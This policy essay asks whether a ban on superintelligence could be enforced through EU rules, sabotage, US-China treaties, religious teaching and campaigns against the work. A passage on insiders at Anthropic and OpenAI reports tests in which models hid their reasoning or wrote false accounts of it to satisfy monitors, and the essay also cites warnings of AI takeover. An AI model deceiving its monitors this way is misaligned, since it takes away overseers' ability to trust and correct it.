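The European Union (EU) can pressure companies that want European customers. Since August 2026 its AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their sale. The Commission can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies sometimes follow European rules everywhere to avoid making two versions of a product.

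But leading AI companies depend much less on Europe than Iceland depended on selling fish to Spain when Iceland gave up part of its alcohol ban. European businesses also rely on American models and data centres, so cutting off access to these would hurt both sides. In August 2025, Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies.

The Act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so a company that built a superintelligence for its own use might never have to decide whether to sell it in Europe. Restricting market access can make developers more careful with the products they sell, but it is a poor way to stop them from building something in private.

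The remaining option is force. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that major powers will sabotage any rival that seems close to dominating the world through AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A government might begin with spying and cyberattacks on a training run, and could bomb the data centre if those failed. If every government expected such attacks, none would gain much by racing ahead.

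Large data centres are easy to find and hard to defend, which supports the argument that governments could enforce a prohibition by threatening to attack them. But governments would need to know when a rival was getting close to developing dangerous AI, and they can't tell that from outside a data centre. Bombing one would also leave the researchers' knowledge intact, along with any copies of the model elsewhere.

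Recent attacks on Iran's nuclear programme suggest what enforcing an AI prohibition by force would involve. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's uranium enrichment sites in June 2025 and attacked the country again in 2026. When Trump and Xi met that November, they were still discussing how to keep Iran from getting nuclear weapons and how to restore normal oil shipments through the Strait of Hormuz. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Because China and the United States both have them, neither could attack the other's data centres without risking nuclear war. A threat of force is more believable against a small country that defies both of them.

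### Could any state play Britain's part?

Britain banned its own slave trade before it pressed other countries to end theirs, and it had the strongest navy in the world. The United States is the only country with comparable power over AI. Its companies lead the field, its government controls exports of the best chips, and its allies make the machines that produce those chips. To follow Britain's example, it would first have to ban its own companies from building superintelligence, but its president opposes much milder rules.

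The United States could change its policy on AI faster than its power changes. The British Parliament rejected abolition of the slave trade in 1791 but passed it in 1807, under a different government. A new president or a serious accident might produce a similar reversal in the United States, though nobody can say whether it would come in time.

Today's British government would like to help but has much less to bargain with. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to broker a global AI agreement when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. As host, he can present a proposal to Trump and Xi. Willing countries could also write a treaty without the great powers, as Canada and others did with landmines. It could bind companies based in the countries that sign, but it would leave out the governments whose companies are closest to superintelligence.

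The United States and China, where companies train nearly all frontier models, could enforce an AI ban on other countries far more effectively together than either could alone. American allies dominate the production of advanced chips, and China processes most of the rare earth metals that electronics manufacturers need. If both governments sincerely wanted a ban, few other countries could get enough chips to defy it for long. Russia could veto UN sanctions, but the United States and China could impose their own.

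Rival powers have worked together to restrict other countries' weapons before. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty while supporting opposite sides in Vietnam. They agreed because neither wanted more countries to have nuclear weapons, and the treaty let both keep theirs. A similar agreement that let the two leading AI powers continue while everyone else stopped would be easier to reach than one that also bound them, but it would do little about a danger that comes mainly from the leaders.

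The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 is a better model, because it required both superpowers to give something up. They destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991 and let each other's inspectors watch. Rivals can therefore accept inspection of their most sensitive weapons for years, though the treaty ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of building a forbidden missile. However, missiles are much easier to count than AI experiments, and in 1987 each side had thousands of other nuclear weapons to rely on.

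Trump and Xi have so far agreed on much less than either of those treaties required. They have a channel for reporting incidents, a promise about military decisions and guardrails that nobody has defined. They were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December 2026. A shared list of dangerous experiments, or an agreement to let each side's experts visit one of the other's data centres, would be better evidence that a joint ban is possible than another statement about human control.

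### What a ban would cost

Kaufmann and Pape put the cost of Britain's campaign at about 1.8 per cent of national income a year, though the true figure may have been much lower. American spending on AI offers a rough comparison. *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree…* (Fortune, 2026) reports four companies' planned capital spending for 2026: about $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta. Together they may spend $740 billion, or about 2.3 per cent of US output, which is roughly $32 trillion.

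On these figures, giving up AI looks a little more expensive than giving up the slave trade. But the two percentages measure different things.

| | Britain, 1808–1867 | United States, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share | 1.8% of national income a year | About 2.3% of output |
| What it counts | Estimated losses, mostly income that Britons gave up | Planned spending by four companies, some of it abroad or not on AI |
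| Why people accepted it | Moral and religious conviction, and pressure from voters | Expectation of profit |
| What they got for the money | No financial return | Buildings, chips and power supplies |
| What it leaves out | Some of what merchants earned by switching to other trades | Everything AI may earn or destroy later |

A ban on superintelligence would waste only part of the $740 billion, because companies would still need data centres to run existing models and could invest some of the rest elsewhere. If a ban redirected half the money into projects that earned 4 per cent a year instead of 10, the country would lose about $22 billion a year on that investment, less than 0.1 per cent of its output. If this happened every year for a decade, the annual loss would grow to about $222 billion, or 0.7 per cent of today's output. Shareholders who had bet on superintelligence could lose much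 more.

The loss would be far larger if superintelligence worked as its developers hope. Suppose it would have raised American growth from 2 to 3 per cent a year. After ten years under a ban, the economy would be about 9 per cent smaller than it could have been. That is five times Britain's sacrifice as a share of income, and it leaves out any diseases superintelligence might have cured. People who expect superintelligence to kill everyone would still think the ban was worth it.

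Britain also knew roughly what its rivals would gain if it gave up the slave trade alone. Planters in Cuba and Brazil took much of Britain's sugar business, but this did not make them a military threat. If the United States kept an AI ban that China secretly broke, the United States might lose its military lead as well as profits.

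## Could churches, scientists and campaigners make dangerous AI development shameful?

China could secretly break an AI ban only if its own researchers agreed to do the work and keep quiet, and some might refuse. Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was mainly because Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. But he had worked in the programme for about fifteen years by then, and tens of thousands of his colleagues stayed. A moral norm can restrain work that inspectors never see, but only if somebody has persuaded the people doing it that it is wrong.

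### What Pope Leo has asked for

Leo XIV is the most prominent religious leader to take up the question. In paragraph 106 of the Vatican's *Magnifica humanitas* (2026), his encyclical on AI, he defends sometimes taking "a slower pace in adopting AI", along with strong laws and independent oversight. Hospitals, schools and employers adopt AI, so he may not be addressing the companies that train it. In paragraph 107 he wants politics to be "capable of slowing things down when everything is accelerating". His main worry there is who decides, and he writes that giving a model good values is not enough if only a few people choose those values.

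Paragraph 110 comes closest to what supporters of a ban want. Leo calls for "disarming" AI, meaning an end to the race for ever more powerful algorithms and larger datasets, and says regulation alone is insufficient. But he adds that disarming AI does not mean rejecting it. He also wants to free AI from monopolies and open it to many cultures, which could conflict with a ban. MIRI's draft treaty would gather powerful chips into a few monitored buildings, while Leo might prefer more countries to have the chips.

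In paragraph 198 of the encyclical, Leo flatly states that it is "not permissible" to entrust lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions to AI. This restricts what people do with AI, not what they build. His choice of the word "disarm" was also partly a response to concerns about weapons. According to OSV News' *Pope Leo XIV tells Vatican press conference AI must be disarmed* (2026), he chose it after talking to industry leaders, including "very troubling voices" who warned him about autonomous weapons that people could not effectively govern.

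A Catholic engineer could therefore read paragraph 111, where Leo asks developers for transparency and responsibility, and return to work on a frontier model with a clear conscience. Paragraph 209 might trouble that engineer more, because Leo warns that researchers who look only at their own field may be unknowingly helping projects that fuel violence and domination. He does not say which projects. The Church's long delay over slavery suggests that a principle without a ruling may restrain nobody for a long time.

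Leo has since spoken more directly about catastrophe. In August he told Catholic legislators that algorithms were creating a new form of domination (Gioino, 2026, *Pope Leo XIV on AI's new 'form of domination'*). On 28 September he told journalists that he was not in "panic mode" but that experts' concerns were not "fake news". He said he wanted to make sure that AI never reaches a point where it could destroy humanity, and was "relatively optimistic" about that (OSV News, 2026, *Pope Leo says AI concerns are real*).

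His practical requests have changed less. On 30 October he told AI researchers at the Vatican that the most urgent need was international institutions with shared standards, independent oversight and ways to hold people to account, according to Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race* (2026). The Future of Life Institute, which co-sponsored the meeting, wants a ban on superintelligence, but the measures Leo listed could equally be used to regulate AI.

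### How far a church's authority reaches

Other religious leaders have mostly asked for supervision too. In 2020 the Vatican launched the Rome Call for AI Ethics, which sets out principles such as transparency and accountability. It does not forbid anyone to build anything, which is why Microsoft could be among the first signatories, along with IBM. Muslim and Jewish leaders signed it in 2023, and Buddhist and Hindu leaders were among those who signed in Hiroshima in 2024.

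Two American evangelical pastors, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, wrote to President Trump in May 2025. They wanted rapid development of AI tools that cure diseases but opposed autonomous machines that are smarter than people and that nobody knows how to control. Both men had advised Trump or prayed with him at public events, so he was more likely to listen to them than to most campaigners, but his policy has not moved in their direction.

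Any church would struggle to be heard in China. Fewer than 1% of Chinese people are Catholic, and the Communist Party requires its roughly 100 million members to be atheists. The Vatican has better access in California. Catholic News Service's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* describes nearly a decade of meetings between the Church and technology executives, called the Minerva Dialogues. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke at the launch of the encyclical. In *Address of the Holy Father Leo XIV*, Leo XIV (2026) accepted Olah's invitation "to walk together". Leo gave a frontier developer a place on the platform, unlike the Quakers, who expelled slave traders. His welcome probably gets the Church a more sympathetic hearing inside AI companies, but it also makes their work look respectable.

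New Mexico offers a rough test of what explicit condemnation can do. Pope Francis said in 2019 that even possessing nuclear weapons was immoral. In January 2022 John Wester, the archbishop of Santa Fe, whose archdiocese includes the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, published a letter calling for nuclear disarmament. The laboratory kept preparing to make plutonium cores for new warheads and finished the first one approved for the stockpile in 2024. Some Catholics may have left or decided not to apply for jobs there, and nobody would have counted them, but enough people were willing to do the work for it to continue.

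### Whether researchers could turn against the work

Duellists worried more about the disapproval of other gentlemen than that of bishops, whom they ignored, and AI researchers may likewise care most about what other researchers think. Some of the most respected people in the field have warned of the dangers. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks won him a Nobel Prize in 2024, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely. He said then that part of him regretted his life's work, and that he consoled himself with the usual excuse that somebody else would have done it. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training models on human feedback, said in a lecture in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported in November 2026.

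Warnings about AI have not made building it shameful, because people can fear what AI will do without thinking less of those who build it. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the wording of the question, put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10 per cent or more. Most of them presumably continued to work on AI.

The best recent evidence of a change comes from inside two leading companies. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people who knew about the internal debates. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Tests had shown models hiding their reasoning, or writing a false account of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could fix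 this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

These people belong to the group whose opinion frontier researchers value most. But the two companies employ thousands, and Mills had only two dozen sources, some of whom worked elsewhere. Those who assigned blame mostly blamed executives, who they feared would choose profit over safety. An honour code against the work would require researchers to look down on colleagues who continue it, and Mills does not report that they do.

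Resignations have had mixed effects. Jan Leike, who led a safety team at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024 and complained publicly that safety had come second to "shiny products". He then joined Anthropic, a rival AI developer, so he was objecting to how one company did the work. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI the same year and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take the shares. Kokotajlo later founded the AI Futures Project, which now campaigns for delay. Sacrifices like his could change what researchers admire, but few have followed him.

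The rewards for staying are very large. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered one 24-year-old researcher about $250 million over four years. Anthropic has since listed its shares on a stock exchange, so its staff can see the market value of what they would lose if the company stopped. Prestige may matter even more to scientists, and it is hard to make people ashamed of a machine that can solve a famous problem. Mills notes that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years.

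Many researchers also believe that careful people should build powerful AI before careless people do. Anyone who believes this will see staying as honourable and resigning as a kind of desertion. The physicist Joseph Rotblat reasoned similarly when he joined the American atomic bomb project, fearing that Germany would get the bomb first. He left after learning in late 1944 that Germany had given up on building one. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist who quit the project for reasons of conscience. His colleagues had joined for much the same reason, but they stayed after it no longer applied. By then the work was close to success, and they wanted to see whether the bomb would explode.

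Biologists have done better at policing their own field. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos. Within about a day, 122 Chinese scientists had signed a statement calling the experiment crazy, and Western scientists condemned it just as quickly. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. So scientists in rival countries can share a professional taboo and enforce it on one of their own. However, hardly anyone stood to make money from gene-edited babies, and everybody could recognise the offence. An AI researcher who finds a cheaper way to train models may not know whether it will help build a superintelligence or a better translation program.

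### Scientists in China

Chinese and Western scientists have jointly named AI work that nobody should do. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of private meetings that began in 2023, brought Hinton and the Canadian researcher Yoshua Bengio together with Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award in 2000 and teaches at Tsinghua University in Beijing. In March 2024 the participants agreed on a set of "red lines" for AI. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. This does not ban recursive self-improvement, because a company could comply by approving each step.

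Yao went further in October 2025, when he and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, signed a public call to prohibit superintelligence. Many of the engineers in China's AI companies trained at Tsinghua, so they will have noticed. The two men do not seem to have suffered for signing, which suggests that the government tolerates this opinion. Younger engineers may not share it. The founder of DeepSeek, one of China's leading developers, has said that his company aims to build AI as capable as people.

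Nobody has published a report like Mills's on a Chinese company. This is weak evidence that Chinese engineers are content, because they take a serious risk by talking to foreign journalists. Beijing has also reportedly advised leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, which makes dialogue harder.

However, government control can also help scientists influence policy. Rotblat helped found the Pugwash conferences, where Soviet and Western scientists discussed nuclear weapons from 1957. Soviet scientists needed official permission to attend, and officials wanted to hear what they had learned. Historians give the conferences some credit for laying the groundwork for the 1963 test ban and the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Scientists may therefore have more influence in China if they brief its leaders than if they try to shame its engineers.

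### Campaigns and public opinion

The Future of Life Institute's statement, which Yao signed, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. Like MIRI's draft treaty, it leaves open the possibility of building superintelligence later. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, Susan Rice, who served in Democratic administrations, Prince Harry, and more than 100,000 other people. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not. All three had signed a one-sentence statement in 2023 that said reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but that statement did not call for them to stop doing anything.

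ControlAI tries to win over legislators individually. Its staff explain the danger in short private meetings and then ask for a public statement of support. By December 2025 more than 100 British parliamentarians had publicly said that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and had asked the government for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. Such regulation is less than the ban ControlAI wants. Campaigners against the slave trade made a similar choice when they did not demand an end to slavery itself. ControlAI is still recruiting early supporters, which is how Finnemore and Sikkink think every norm begins.

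Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November 2026, according to Claims Journal. They want a judge to block further development of the most advanced models under California's laws against unfair business practices, and they cite warnings from the companies' own leaders about the threat to humanity. The main law requires private plaintiffs to show that they have lost money or property, so the case could fail before the court hears any arguments about superintelligence. If the case proceeds, lawyers may be able to question executives under oath. But using executives' warnings against them gives other executives a reason to stop issuing warnings.

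Opinion surveys suggest that campaigners could attract many supporters, at least in the West. The Future of Life Institute and ControlAI each commissioned a poll on building very powerful AI, while the Pew Research Center and the polling company Ipsos asked more general questions about AI in many countries.

| Survey | Who answered | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | 2,000 American adults | Whether anyone should develop superhuman AI | 64% said not until it is proved safe and controllable, or never; 5% supported fast development with little regulation |
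| YouGov for ControlAI, 2025 | 2,344 British adults | Outlawing the development of AI smarter than humans | 60% in favour |
| Pew, 2025 | Adults in 25 countries | Feelings about the growing use of AI in daily life | More concerned than excited: 50% in the United States and Italy, 16% in South Korea |
| Ipsos, 2024 | Adults in 32 countries | Whether products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks | Agreed: 83% in China, 39% in the United States, 36% in the Netherlands |

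The first two polls come from organisations that wanted a particular answer, and the American one groups people who would allow superintelligence once it is safe with people who would never allow it. All four surveys predate the hacking incident at Hugging Face, so opinion may have hardened since. The difference between China and the United States is the most important result for an international norm. Ipsos's Chinese sample is more urban and better educated than the country as a whole, but the bias would have to be enormous for the Chinese public to be ready to despise AI researchers despite the 83 per cent result.

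### Geoffrey Miller's case for stigma

In May 2023 the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller predicted that the public would come to regard AI research as evil and that this could delay human-level AI for decades. He argued that most forecasters considered how hard the technical problems were but assumed a continuing supply of money and talent, which he thought moral disgust could cut off.

Miller expected the anger to begin with the harm that ordinary AI did. Lawyers, accountants and programmers who lost their jobs would have the education and free time to organise. Sexual chatbots and fake pornography would outrage both conservatives and feminists, and criminals would use AI to hurt people. The disgust would then spread to anyone connected with AI. Researchers' friends would drop them, and many researchers would leave the field because they were used to admiration and could easily find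 other work in computing. Investors would sell their shares in AI companies, and banks, landlords and chip suppliers would refuse the companies' business. He thought a worldwide ban was probably impossible without such a stigma and would be much easier with one, since ordinary people would report anyone who broke it.

This is a serious argument because it explains how a norm could restrain people whom no inspector is watching. More than three years later, though, talent has kept moving into AI, investment has soared, and researchers earn more than ever. Miller allowed twenty years for the backlash, so he may still be right.

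Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks protests against data centres, estimated that local opposition had blocked or delayed $64 billion of American projects between May 2024 and March 2025. Most of the protesters were worried about electricity bills, water and noise, but they could still slow down frontier AI, much as some British abolitionists helped the cause while pursuing other aims.

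Activists have already tried Miller's idea about suppliers on another industry. From 1999 a British group tried to close Huntingdon Life Sciences, which tested drugs and chemicals on animals, by harassing the firms that served it. Its bank, its insurers and several stockbrokers dropped it. The company survived because the British government gave it an account at the Bank of England and arranged insurance. A government would probably do at least as much for an AI company it considered vital to national security.

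### How stigma could go wrong

The Huntingdon campaign also turned violent. Attackers beat the company's managing director with clubs outside his home in 2001, and courts later jailed the campaign's leaders for blackmail. Miller warned that violence almost always damages a cause. In November 2025 OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay indoors after an alleged threat from a man who had belonged to the protest group Stop AI, which said it was committed to non-violence. A movement that tells people AI developers may kill everyone cannot be sure that none of its supporters will turn to violence.

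Stigma could also become partisan. So far it has not, at least in the United States, where Pew found in 2025 that 50 per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI. If one party made contempt for AI researchers part of its identity, many supporters of the other would defend them. A law passed by one party might then last only until the next election.

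Shame could also drive away the most careful researchers. Suppose that 30 of a company's 100 researchers are unusually careful. If shame persuades 20 of them and 5 of the others to leave, the company loses a quarter of its researchers, and the careful share falls from 30 to 13 per cent. The work would probably slow down, and the people still doing it would take more risks. This would make a catastrophe less likely only if haste were a greater threat than carelessness.

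Companies might respond to public disgust by hiding their work. Mills reports that people at Anthropic and OpenAI were already debating whether to stop releasing frontier models and use them only internally. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". But the public will find it harder to condemn a model it never sees. Governments could also move the research into military laboratories, where secrecy is normal and the staff are used to disapproval.

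Finally, people may direct their disgust at everyday AI tools rather than at dangerous AI development. A student who uses a chatbot to write an essay, or an illustrator who uses an image generator, is easy to ridicule, though neither is bringing superintelligence closer. ControlAI and the evangelical pastors try to prevent this confusion by praising AI that helps medicine and science. But the chatbot and the dangerous model may come from the same company and run on the same chips, and few people will study the difference. Germany's public fear of nuclear technology was similarly misdirected. The country closed its last nuclear power stations in April 2023 but still has American nuclear bombs on its territory.
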